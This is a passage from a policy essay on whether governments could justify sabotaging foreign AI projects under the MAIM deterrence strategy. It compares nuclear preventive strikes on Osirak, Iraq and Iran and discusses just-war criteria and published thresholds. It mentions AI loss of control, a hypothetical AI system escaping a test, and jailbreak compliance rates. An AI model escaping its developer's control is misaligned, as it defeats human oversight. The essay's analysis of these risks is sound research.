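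Cheney said on television on 16 March that ElBaradei was wrong. The next day Bush told Americans that the intelligence left "no doubt" that Iraq still had and was hiding some of the most lethal weapons ever devised. The invasion began within days. The United States and Britain based their legal case mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions rather than on the new doctrine. They argued that Iraq had broken its duty to disarm under those resolutions, and that this revived the permission to use force that the Council had given in 1990. Most members of the Council wanted to give the inspectors more time, so the two governments and Spain stopped seeking a new resolution.

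The Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people sent by the United States and its allies to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. It had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. American officials were wrong about the weapons, though they were right that Saddam had ambitions and was hiding something. The group concluded that he had wanted to restart his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and had let others think he still had weapons partly to deter Iran.

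Bush also appointed a commission to find out how the intelligence agencies had failed. In March 2005 it reported that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Analysts knew that Iraq had deceived inspectors in the past, so they assumed it still had weapons. They treated missing evidence as a sign that it was hiding them well, so a country that had disarmed could not easily have proved it to them.

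The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, although it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. But Bush had not authorized it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, so it could explain why the agencies had been wrong about the weapons but could not determine whether better intelligence would have stopped the war.

The Security Council never ruled on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the United States and Britain could have vetoed any condemnation. The UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, said in 2004 that the invasion had been illegal. A UN panel he had appointed later proposed changes to the Council and criteria for the legitimate use of force.

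### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies still believed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran had more enriched uranium than any country without nuclear weapons had ever had.

The IAEA reported at the end of May that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the agency's board declared that Iran was breaking its safeguards obligations, mainly because it had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites.

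Israel attacked the next day. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had taken new steps towards making a weapon and could have one within a year, or within months. When a reporter reminded President Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he didn't care what she said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that week that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Trump did not ask Congress for permission before American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

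These statements conflict less than they seem to, because the officials were applying different tests. Gabbard's testimony to Congress was about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. During the fighting, the White House said that Iran had everything it needed except its leader's order, and could finish a weapon a couple of weeks after receiving it. Gabbard then gave a similar assessment, estimating weeks to months. The American government had moved from testing for intention to testing for capability without saying so. With the same intelligence in June 2025, a government that tested for intention would have waited, while one that tested for capability might have attacked.

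The Security Council did not condemn Israel this time. Russia and China criticized the attacks, while the G7 said Israel had a right to defend itself. Iran and the United States were due to hold more talks on 15 June, two days after Israel attacked, so Israel had not exhausted peaceful means by the standard the United States applied to it in 1981.

Iran then restricted the IAEA's inspectors, who could not visit the bombed enrichment sites and could no longer say where all the uranium was. When the United States and Israel began a much larger war on 28 February 2026, they therefore had less independent evidence about Iran's programme than before the first attack.

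They also gave more reasons for this war. Trump said the aim was to remove imminent threats from the Iranian government. He accused it of trying to rebuild its nuclear programme and of developing missiles that could soon reach the United States, and urged Iranians to take over their government. A few days later Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said the United States had struck first because it knew that Israel was about to attack and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces.

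Rubio's reason is the closest of these to real preemption, because he expected an attack within days. But Iran would have been responding to an attack by an American ally, and the United States might have been able to prevent that first attack. Rubio's reason also doesn't address whether Iran was close to having a bomb. Grossi said in the first week of the war that the agency had no evidence Iran was building one, although its uranium stockpile and its refusal to give inspectors full access were serious concerns. A government with several reasons can drop one that turns out to be wrong and rely on another.

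### Inspectors and the cost of error

The table compares what the inspectors had reported with the test each government used.

| Case | Government's test | Inspectors' evidence at the time | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1964 | A nuclear China would be "intolerable" | No inspections | Wrong about the bomb's fuel and timing; China proved cautious |
| Osirak, 1981 | An enemy was developing weapons of mass destruction | All nuclear material accounted for | Saddam probably wanted a bomb, but the reactor suited the purpose badly |
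| Iraq, 2003 | A growing threat from hidden weapons | No sign of a nuclear programme; gaps in the records of other weapons | No stockpiles |
| Iran, 2025 | Iran could build a bomb quickly | A large stockpile and broken safeguards, but no proof of a bomb effort | Unclear, as inspectors lost access |

Inspectors did not prevent any of the three attacks, even in 2003, when their evidence was most reassuring. Governments that wanted to attack had reasons to discount that evidence, such as the secret programme that inspectors had missed in the 1980s. Some distrust was reasonable, but no inspection can reassure a government that distrusts inspectors enough. Governments readily cited alarming findings, as in Iran, so inspectors' evidence counted for more when it supported an attack than when it didn't.

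These cases probably make inspections look weaker than they are, because when inspectors reassure a government and it never seriously considers an attack, historians have little to write about. The inspectors also affected what happened after the attacks. Eklund's testimony helped the Security Council condemn Israel without having to trust Iraq, and ElBaradei's report made it much harder for the United States to say that everyone had made the same mistake.

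Few of the people responsible were penalised for their errors. The United States suspended aircraft deliveries to Israel after Osirak, as Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft* (1981) records, but resumed them that summer. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* reports that the IAEA also suspended technical assistance to Israel. The Security Council had said Iraq was owed redress, but Iraq never received it.

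After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies and American voters re-elected Bush, who gave the Presidential Medal of Freedom to George Tenet, the head of the CIA when it misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes. The United States paid Iraq no reparations, but the Security Council made Iraq pay about $52 billion for its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which Iraq finished paying only in 2022. The UN can force an aggressor to pay reparations, but not if the aggressor has a veto or is a close ally of a state that has one.

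The error over Iraq also became known only because the United States occupied the country and could search it. No such search would follow if the United States or China sabotaged an AI project in the other's territory. If the project then failed to produce superintelligence, the saboteur could say that the sabotage had worked and the target could say that the project had never been dangerous, but neither could prove it.

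### Where AI differs

Iraq and Iran had both promised not to make nuclear weapons when they signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their accusers could point to a specific promise and other states could ask whether they had broken it. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may be or how much AI research a country may automate. In this respect, an American or Chinese AI project resembles China's nuclear programme in 1964, which broke no promise China had made. Robert Johnson's problem with timing may also recur, since someone could pass a limit before states finish negotiating it.

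AI has no international inspectorate. Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, could tell the Security Council that France had delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium to Iraq and that none of it was missing. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and a country that wants more has to mine it, buy it or steal it. Inspectors can count chips in much the same way, but they can't count improvements in algorithms. Outside evaluators such as METR need a company's permission to look at anything.

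Most advanced AI also has an obvious civilian use. Blum could ask why Iraq wanted a reactor when it had so much oil, and Iran has struggled to explain why it needs uranium enriched to 60%. Such questions are useful because few peaceful programmes would have these features. A company asked why it wants another 100,000 chips can say that it has customers. A government would therefore probably raise more false alarms over AI than over reactors.

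The nuclear programmes in these cases belonged to governments, which could decide to stop them, but private companies own most of the leading AI projects. A government might not even know how far a company on its territory had got. Attacking an AI project would also hurt more bystanders. Israel bombed Osirak on a Sunday because it expected the foreign experts to be away, whereas a large data centre serves customers in many countries at all hours, perhaps including the attacker's own citizens.

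AI could also be more dangerous than the programmes in these cases, so MAIM's proponents could fairly say that the Chinese example is too reassuring. Robert Johnson expected China to be cautious because the United States would still have far more nuclear weapons. If superintelligence gave one state a strategic monopoly, its rivals would have no such advantage to restrain it. Johnson's method would still be useful, because he asked what China could do with nuclear weapons, and a similar study of superintelligence might find a much greater danger. But someone would have to do the study before a crisis, and senior officials would have to read it.

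None of these governments attacked a country that had nuclear weapons. American officials kept discussing action against China after its 1964 nuclear test, but the most senior ones no longer thought it practical unless China first committed major aggression. The United States, China and Russia all have nuclear weapons, so each has a strong reason to avoid bombing the others' data centres. This makes an open attack less likely and covert sabotage more attractive.

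Israel used both covert sabotage and an open air strike against Iraq's reactor programme. According to Reiter, Israeli agents set off explosions at a plant near Toulouse in April 1979, damaging the reactor cores before France could deliver them. When Israel bombed the reactor two years later, it published its reasons the next day and had to defend them before the Security Council, where Eklund could contradict its claims about a secret laboratory. The Council held no debate about the Toulouse explosions. Most of MAIM's escalation ladder is closer to the Toulouse sabotage than to the air strike.

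## Whether the safety reason can be separated from the pursuit of dominance

If a government sabotages an AI project in secret, the way Israel sabotaged Iraq's reactor cores in France in 1979, it does not have to give a reason. If it does have to explain itself, under MAIM it can give two reasons: the rival might have lost control of its AI, or it might have kept control and used the AI to dominate everyone else. Other states will care which reason applies, even if a frightened government may not, because the two reasons justify different actions.

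### Two reasons with different consequences

Loss of control would be dangerous whoever caused it. Hendrycks and colleagues think it is "highly likely and the default" if people start a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards, and they compare several powers taking that risk to Russian roulette. A government that believed this would have as much reason to stop a recursion at home as one abroad, and could do so at home without risking a war. The US government would probably have to start at home, since on public evidence the leading American projects meet the tests for a destabilizing project first.

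An American official might reply that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic offers some evidence for this. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations. American government testers also found that, when they used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. But the second finding is about misuse by customers. A model that refuses every malicious request could still escape its developer's control, so these figures are weak evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of its AI. And if the official's real concern is carelessness, he should be just as worried about careless American companies.

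The fear of domination depends on who would hold the power. An official in Washington has much less reason to fear an American strategic monopoly than a Chinese one, and the reverse is true for an official in Beijing. Both may worry too little about their own governments. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon remarks that if AI could confer godlike powers, no accountability mechanism would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with them.

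If the target gained better control over its AI, the safety reason for sabotage would weaken but the dominance reason would strengthen, so the target can't satisfy a saboteur who is free to switch between them.

### Coercion or self-defence

In March 2025 three RAND researchers responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* with a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the one being unilateral and coercive, and that a rival threatening to sabotage its project is trying to keep some balance of power. They say such a threat can be proportionate against a bid for complete power, which could defeat the nuclear deterrent that protects everyone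 else. They also expect international norms to change once security officials understand the stakes, making sabotage easier for governments to justify at home and abroad.

Both sides can be describing sabotage correctly, because an act can be unilateral force and also self-defence. Tackling a burglar is both, provided the person really is a burglar. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply works if the rival is bidding for complete power, but under MAIM the state that wants to commit the sabotage decides whether it is.

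The reply also works much better for some saboteurs than for others. Suppose that country A is six months ahead of country B in AI, and that sabotage would set its target back by six months. If B sabotages A, the gap closes and neither side is ahead. If A sabotages B, A's lead doubles to 12 months. B can say that it acted to keep a balance of power. A can't say this, because it was already ahead and is now further ahead. (B's defence has limits too. If B set A back by a year, B would end up six months ahead and would have replaced one imbalance with another.)

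States have an incentive both to secure AGI's advantages for themselves and to deny them to rivals. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether either aim could tempt states to go to war. Karl Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, notes that preventive attack could appeal to a state that already had AGI and was determined to keep its advantage. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists slowing down competitors as one of a racing state's two priorities. It doesn't count MAIM as racing, because mutual deterrence is supposed to slow both sides down. By that reasoning, a leader that sabotages a follower while continuing its own project is racing.

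A leader can make one version of the balance-of-power defence by arguing that a follower that started a recursion first might jump ahead and leave the leader behind. Stokes imagined roughly this case, a surprise Chinese breakthrough. But the leader would need evidence that the follower was about to overtake it by a wide margin. A follower that was only about to catch up would be creating the balance of power that Hendrycks and Khoja want to protect.

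A leader's best argument for sabotaging a follower is that the follower was about to lose control of its AI. This argument doesn't depend on who is ahead, so it may well be true. But a leader that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same argument. A leader's safety claims therefore deserve more suspicion than a laggard's, though both may be sincere.

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, combine deterrence with "competitiveness", which includes making advanced chips at home and adopting AI-enabled weapons. They hope their strategy will keep "the broader Western world" at the forefront. They can want this without hypocrisy, because they reject an American project to monopolize superintelligence and warn that superiority is not the same as security. A state that fell far behind might also be unable to deter anyone. Even Mazarr, who wants the United States and China to promise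 not to attack each other's AI, says that the United States must keep investing so that it doesn't fall decisively behind. But staying level with a rival is a more modest aim than staying at the forefront, and a Chinese reader could reasonably wonder which of these aims American sabotage would serve.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states compete and try to preserve their relative power because they want to be safe. If they are right, looking for a pure safety motive will often be hopeless, because the same official can sincerely fear an AI disaster and believe that his country will be safer if it stays ahead.

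### Why sincere assurances do not settle the matter

A leader could try to calm its rivals by promising not to dominate them. But the rivals might not believe the promise even if it were sincere, for reasons political scientists worked out long before superintelligence was a concern.

War is destructive, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why rational states sometimes fail to reach one, and finds two main reasons. One is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that they may be unable to commit credibly to a settlement that both prefer. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces preventive war to this commitment problem, which large, rapid shifts in power can cause. In *Will competition over advanced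 AI lead to war*, Delaney applies Fearon's two explanations to superintelligence and thinks that both contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war, especially the commitment problem.

For example, suppose A and B each have 50 of something worth 100. If B sabotages A's AI project, each loses 10 in the conflict and ends up with 40. A offers to take 55 and leave B with 45 if B lets A build superintelligence. Both prefer this deal to a conflict.

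But once A has superintelligence, it could take everything, lose 5 in the process, and end up with 95, which is 40 more than if it kept its promise. If B expects A to do this, B expects to get nothing, so it sabotages the project now and keeps 40. A may fully intend to keep its word, but B has to consider what A will want once nothing holds it back.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could solve this problem, and how it might convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI made that easy. It identifies two difficulties. The first is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may not deter it when it is far richer and stronger than everyone else. In the example, A would need to face a penalty of more than 40, and B would need to be confident that someone could still impose it.

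The second difficulty is that intentions change. New people take office, and those already in office may want different things once they have the chance to dominate. A promise from one American president is weak evidence of what the next one will do. The government would also have to give assurances about private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the game of Go as an extension of American state power.

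Making a permanent sacrifice, such as giving up a valuable project, doesn't necessarily prove a state's good intentions. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive attack, since it expects to dominate everyone later. It will therefore make the same sacrifice and wait. They see more promise in penalties that depend on later behaviour, such as assets that a state places in escrow and loses if it breaks its promise. Even these might be too small compared with what the state could gain. The most reassuring measure would be to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it, but nobody knows how to do that reliably.

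The example's bleak result depends on B being certain that A would dominate it. Suppose instead that B is unsure whether superintelligence would allow A to dominate, whether A is on course to build it, and whether A would use it that way. If B leaves the project alone, it gets 45 unless all three are true, so it should hold back as long as the chance of all three is below about 11%. If B puts each of them at 50%, given the ones before it, the combined chance is 12.5% and B attacks. If A persuades B to lower just the last estimate to 40%, the combined chance falls to 10% and B holds back.

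Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence. Patell and Guest criticize them for not considering that a state might deliberately build that trust. They argue that, under realistic uncertainty, the United States may only need to make its rivals somewhat more confident.

Fearon doubts that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, which gives B another reason to lower its estimates. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States. Its nuclear weapons still make it very dangerous to invade, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up. If nuclear weapons would still protect B from a much stronger A, the shift in power is less frightening and A's promise matters less. This weakens the case for sabotage to prevent dominance, but it doesn't reassure B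 that A will keep control of its AI.

The commitment problem also applies to the saboteur. Suppose A stops B's project purely because A fears an accident, and this doubles A's lead. A can't guarantee how a later government will use that lead, so B has reason to fear it even if B believes A's stated motive.

### Whether it matters who is ahead

One answer is that some countries can be trusted with a lead more than others. In *2028*, Anthropic argues that the political systems of the countries that build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it, and that democratically elected governments should have this responsibility. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go. AI might remove that need. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric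 data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not have managed.

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China through tighter export controls on chips and measures to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. It does not propose sabotage. But in the earlier example, a single successful attack extended A's lead from six months to 12, so an official who accepted Anthropic's goal could be tempted to use sabotage to reach it faster.

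Anthropic also connects the lead to safety. It expects companies in a close race to release models without prudent precautions, and governments to avoid regulating them for fear of falling behind. It thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to be productive when the United States has a large advantage. If all of this is right, an American lead is a safety measure, and the safety reason for sabotaging a Chinese project can't be separated from the pursuit of dominance.

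This part of the argument is weaker than the part about repression. A Chinese official could equally say that Chinese companies would be more careful if they were two years ahead. Each country would then have a safety reason to pull ahead of the other, and they can't both succeed. A large lead gives the leader time to be careful, but the leader could use that time to extend its lead instead, and its rivals couldn't enforce a promise not to.

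*Against racing to AGI* argues that a race is a bad idea whoever wins. A winner could lose control of its AI, provoke a preventive war, or gradually hand over power to AI systems that do exactly what each user wants. Better technical control would address only the first danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race. In their illustrative payoff table, the usual view gives 4 to a country that races alone, 3 each to two countries that both hold back, and 2 each to two that both race. To account for the dangers of a race and doubts about whether the winner could really dominate, they lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and the payoff when both race to 1. Racing alone is then no better than mutual restraint. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, and someone more afraid of Chinese dominance would choose different ones.

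They are undecided about deterrence by sabotage. It could slow a race, but it could also lead to nuclear escalation. They can't say whether escalation is more likely with deterrence or with a race. They think deterrence would be especially worth considering if there were substantial evidence that an AI catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was imminent.

American security also differs from international security. An American lead might make Americans safer while making China, Russia and some neutral countries feel less safe, and they could respond by arming themselves, working together or attacking first. Even a democracy could dislike one state having the final say over everyone else. The argument for democratic leadership also assumes that the leading country stays democratic. If AI lets rulers do without the cooperation of police and soldiers, it also removes an obstacle for an elected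 leader who wants to stay in power.

People have good reason to prefer that power go to a government that has to face elections and courts rather than to one that runs the surveillance system in Xinjiang. But a project is not more likely to go out of control because it is in the less trustworthy country. A government that sabotages a Chinese project because it fears Chinese power should say so and not call the attack a safety measure.

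### Right intention and just fear

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that a just war requires legitimate authority, a just cause and a right intention. On his view, a ruler who has been wronged but fights out of greed or a desire to dominate lacks the right intention.

Hardly any government would meet a standard of right intention that ruled out selfish motives. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), probably the best-known modern book on the subject, accepts mixed motives. Its main example is India's 1971 invasion of East Pakistan, which stopped the Pakistani army's massacres and led to the creation of Bangladesh. India also wanted to weaken Pakistan and send millions of refugees home. Walzer still counts the invasion as a humanitarian intervention because India's motives all led it to the same course of action, which was the one the Bengalis were asking for.

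On this view, a government that wants to keep its lead could still be justified in sabotaging a dangerous project if it did only what a government concerned solely with safety would have done. It would have to halt the dangerous work and leave the company's other business alone. It also could not copy the model first, since a government can hardly say that an AI is too dangerous to exist and then take one for itself. Stokes's recommendation that the United States prepare to steal Chinese AGI technology makes sense as a way to compete, but not as a way to prevent an accident. Countries with no AI project of their own are a rough equivalent of the Bengalis, because they would suffer from a loss of control but gain little from A's lead. If they wanted A to act, that would be better evidence than anything A said about itself.

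Walzer also thinks a state may strike first before an attack is imminent, but only if its fear is a just fear. He sets three conditions for this. The other side must clearly intend harm, it must be actively preparing in a way that makes this intention dangerous, and waiting must greatly increase the risk. He does not think a rival's growing power is enough. If it were, states would have grounds for war whenever the balance of power shifted.

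The dominance reason has trouble meeting Walzer's first condition, an intent to injure. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that waiting could be very dangerous if superintelligence brings complete power, and a recursion might count as active preparation. But a company that automates its research to make better products has not shown that it intends to injure anyone. When Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as a way to maintain a balance of power, they use the kind of argument that Walzer rejects. They could answer that he was thinking of gradual shifts between states that could still defend themselves afterwards, and that a strategic monopoly would be different. That is a good answer if a monopoly is close, which brings back the problem of evidence.

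Loss of control doesn't fit Walzer's conditions, because nobody intends it. It is more like the danger to a country downstream from a neighbour's failing dam. The neighbour means no harm, but the country downstream may still be entitled to act if the neighbour refuses to repair the dam. It would normally be expected to warn the neighbour and offer help first, though, and its complaint would seem odd if its own dam were worse.

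Walzer was writing about war, and much of MAIM's escalation ladder falls short of that. He later suggested that force short of war needs its own rules, which could be more permissive. A brief, reversible disruption might therefore need less justification than an air strike. The question of motive would still remain. People still dispute the motive for invading Iraq more than 20 years later, despite official inquiries and many leaked and declassified documents.

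### Signs of a safety motive

Outsiders can't observe a government's motives directly, but they can look for sacrifices it would make if it cared about safety but not if it only cared about its lead. Mueller advises in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that rivals will believe a state's actions over its words when the two conflict. The arguments above suggest four actions to look for.

The first is accepting the same limit. A degree of automation that is too dangerous in B is also too dangerous in A. In the earlier example, A's attack increased its lead from six months to 12. If A also paused its own work for six months, its lead would return to six, and it would have gained nothing. The limit has to restrict A in practice, though. A leader that has already passed a threshold could propose that everyone stop there, which would preserve its advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty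 let five states keep nuclear weapons while requiring all other members to forgo them, and other countries have complained about this ever since.

A second sign that the saboteur is acting for safety is that it opens its own sites to inspection. Otherwise, B has to take A's word that A has paused. A could also leave its data centres exposed to sabotage, as MAIM recommends, so that B could punish it for cheating. Mueller warns that this reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage, and American AI is spread over so many sites and companies that it would be hard to make vulnerable enough.

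The third is treating allies the same way as rivals. A company in a friendly country can lose control of its AI just as easily, so a government worried about accidents should put similar pressure on its friends. Finally, the sabotage should stop once the danger ends. If B's company fixes the problem, a government worried about an accident has no reason to continue, whereas one that wants to stay ahead will look for another reason.

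To illustrate the four signs, suppose a company in B hands over nearly all of its AI research to its own systems, and some of them escape from a test. Then A disables the company's main data centre with a cyberattack, sets B back by six months, and announces that it has prevented a loss of control.

| Sign | What A does next | If A cares about safety | If A wants to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
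| Accepting the same limit | Pauses its own automated research for three months | It thinks its safeguards need less work | It wants a longer lead |
| Opening its own sites | Admits inspectors from neutral countries to two data centres, but none from B | It is afraid of spies | It is working somewhere else |
| Treating allies alike | Privately warns an ally with a similar project and sends engineers to help | The ally listened, and B had ignored the same warning | It spares its friends |
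| Stopping once the danger ends | Keeps threatening B for two months after B installs new safeguards | It needs time to check them | It is looking for another excuse |

A has done something under every heading, and each choice has an innocent explanation. Some of these explanations can be checked. If A never warned B before the attack, the difference between how it treated B and how it treated its ally looks much worse. The overall effect on the race is also easier to judge than A's motive. A's lead has grown from six months to nine, because it set B back by six months and paused for only three. B and other countries could fairly ask A to pause for another three months, whatever its motive was.

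Even a perfect score would not prove much about A's intentions. As Patell and Guest explain, an aggressive state will copy a costly signal if the prize is large enough, and a six-month pause is a small sacrifice for permanent dominance. Inspections could also leave B in doubt, because B would have to know both that the AI systems it can see are harmless and that A has no others. Inspectors can help with the first, but the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the country. Even if A passed every test this year, it could elect a government with different aims next year.

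A poor score can mislead too. A government might be terrified of an accident and still refuse to pause because it fears a third country, or refuse inspections because B would use them to steal its models. Nobody can see whether A stops once the danger ends until after A has attacked, and if the attack stays secret, other countries won't know there is anything to compare. Before any attack, a government can accept the same limits, open its sites and pressure its allies, so these are the signs that could inform a decision to sabotage.

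None of the signs shows whether B was really about to lose control. A government could mean well but misread its intelligence and destroy a harmless project, or it could care only about its lead and happen to stop a real disaster.

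## Whether published criteria could constrain the decision

A government that might one day sabotage a foreign AI project could publish its criteria for doing so now. Nobody would enforce the criteria, and the government would still decide for itself whether a project met them. But publishing them could make a bad decision harder to reach, partly because officials would have chosen the criteria before they had a particular project in mind and knew which answer they wanted.

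### What criteria can do without a judge

The simplest use of published criteria is to warn the target company, which needs to know what would provoke sabotage in order to avoid it. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) find some indication that international crises are most prone to escalation in their early stages. In many cases, neither side understands the other's red lines or how its own actions will look. Publishing the criteria could let governments do some of this learning before a crisis.

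Published criteria work as a warning only if they reach the right people. *Against racing to AGI* borrows a worry from nuclear security that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". With AI, that person might be a company executive who starts a training run without knowing how a foreign government will see it.

Specific criteria also let others check a government's claim. If the test is whether AI leads more than half of a project's research, the company, neutral states and the government's own legislators can ask what the share was and how it was measured. Under a test of "unacceptable risk", they can only ask whether officials really found the risk unacceptable.

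Finally, published criteria make inconsistency visible. When the American government switched from a test of Iran's intentions to a test of its capabilities in June 2025, it never announced the change. If it had published the first test, officials would have had to explain why they had changed it.

### Precise rules and open standards

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a precise rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is an open standard. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, but it penalises some safe driving and permits some that is dangerous. The standard can be adapted to every case, but nobody knows exactly what it forbids until someone applies it.

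Hendrycks and Khoja defend open standards partly by arguing that tax law is "particularly fragile" because it is one of the few areas of law without vague terms. Precise tax rules do invite people to arrange their affairs just inside them, but tax law also contains open standards. American courts can disregard a transaction that has no real purpose except to save tax, and Congress wrote that doctrine into statute in 2010.

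Tax law combines precise rules with a vague rule against exploiting their loopholes. Like the legal standard of "reasonable" conduct, the vague rule works because a court applies it. A state threatening sabotage has no court above it, so precise rules, which anyone can apply, are more useful here than in ordinary law, even though they leave loopholes.

A government could use both a precise threshold and an open-ended standard. If a rival's project crossed the threshold, the government would have to ask the rival for an explanation. It would use the open-ended standard to decide whether to take harsher action. A badly placed threshold would then lead to an unnecessary conversation rather than an attack.

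### Three existing tests

Lawyers have argued for nearly two centuries about when a state may strike first, and three of their answers could serve as models for published criteria. None deals with AI, and because all three concern armed force, they fit an air strike better than covert disruption.

The oldest published criterion is the *Caroline* test, which was raised in the debate over Osirak and is named after a ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* traces the test to an 1841 letter from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, to the British minister in Washington. Webster said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

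Britain's next envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this wording but still thought the raid had met the test. Waxman (2018) writes in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* that the two governments agreed on the law and agreed to disagree on the facts. So the most famous criterion for striking first did not settle the case that produced it. It may still have been useful, because it gave both governments a way to close the argument without either admitting fault. In 1841 an American general had put the risk of war with Britain at 50%, which was probably too high, and soon after the exchange the two countries settled most of their border disputes by treaty. Not much of this was due to the criterion, since both governments already wanted better relations.

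Lawyers now cite the *Caroline* as a case about attacks that have not happened yet. Waxman, reviewing a book by the law professor Craig Forcese, points out that this misreads the history, because the Canadian rebels whom the ship supplied had occupied Canadian territory and shelled the mainland weeks before the raid. He and Forcese both think Webster's words need not be a bright-line rule.

Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, gives governments more room. Daniel Bethlehem was the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser until 2011, and he wrote 16 principles about attacks by terrorists and other non-state groups, drawing on a debate that had gone on largely in private within and between governments. He keeps the word "imminent" but lets a government weigh several things when deciding whether it applies:

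- the nature and immediacy of the threat
- the probability of an attack
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity
- the likely scale of the harm
- whether there will be another chance to act effectively with less damage to bystanders

Under Bethlehem's principles, a government need not know where an attack will happen or what form it will take before striking first, provided it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. The British and Australian attorneys general both endorsed the principles in 2017, so governments are sometimes willing to publish criteria for striking first. Critics objected that the principles presented the legal opinions of powerful states as if they were the practice of all states.

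Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, goes further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He thinks the *Caroline* test was always about necessity and that imminence is only one part of it. On his reading, a state must show that an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or its equivalent, that alternatives to force have failed or are impracticable, and that competent intelligence shows that force is needed now. He would allow a "last chance" attack on a state about to reach "strategic immunity", the point at which the consequences of attacking it would be too severe. MAIM's proponents make nearly the same argument about superintelligence. But Oakley is writing about weapons, and he wants evidence that the adversary intends to use them.

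The third model is stricter about who may act. After the invasion of Iraq, a 16-member panel appointed by Kofi Annan wrote the United Nations report *A more secure world* (2004). The panel accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, but said that a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Security Council. If the Council refuses, the panel reasoned, there is still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat is by definition not imminent. The panel rejected a unilateral right to preventive war because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

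The panel then proposed five criteria for the Council to consider before authorizing force:

- **Seriousness of threat:** the danger is clear and grave enough to justify force.
- **Proper purpose:** the main aim is to stop that danger, whatever other motives are present.
- **Last resort:** the Council has explored every non-military option and has reasonable grounds to think that none will work.
- **Proportional means:** the action is the minimum necessary in scale, duration and intensity.
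- **Balance of consequences:** the action has a reasonable chance of success and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

The panel acknowledged that the criteria would not give answers with "push-button predictability". It hoped they would make agreement in the Security Council more likely and states less tempted to bypass it. It also wanted individual states to subscribe to them. Kofi Annan put the idea to world leaders in 2005, but they left it out of their summit declaration.

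### A training cluster that also serves hospitals

Suppose country A believes a company in country B will begin an intelligence recursion within three months, using a large training cluster. The cluster also holds patient records for 200 hospitals and runs online services for 30 million people. Country A could covertly disrupt the training or destroy the cluster in an air strike.

Under Webster's test, A may not strike, because three months leaves plenty of time for deliberation and nobody is attacking A. Bethlehem's factors are easier to satisfy, because an official in A could say that the harm would be enormous and that there will be no later chance to prevent it. But the official would still have to show that an armed attack was coming, and a company's research programme is not an armed attack.

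The panel's five criteria are more informative, but they were meant for a Council with many members, whereas A would be using them to judge its own case.

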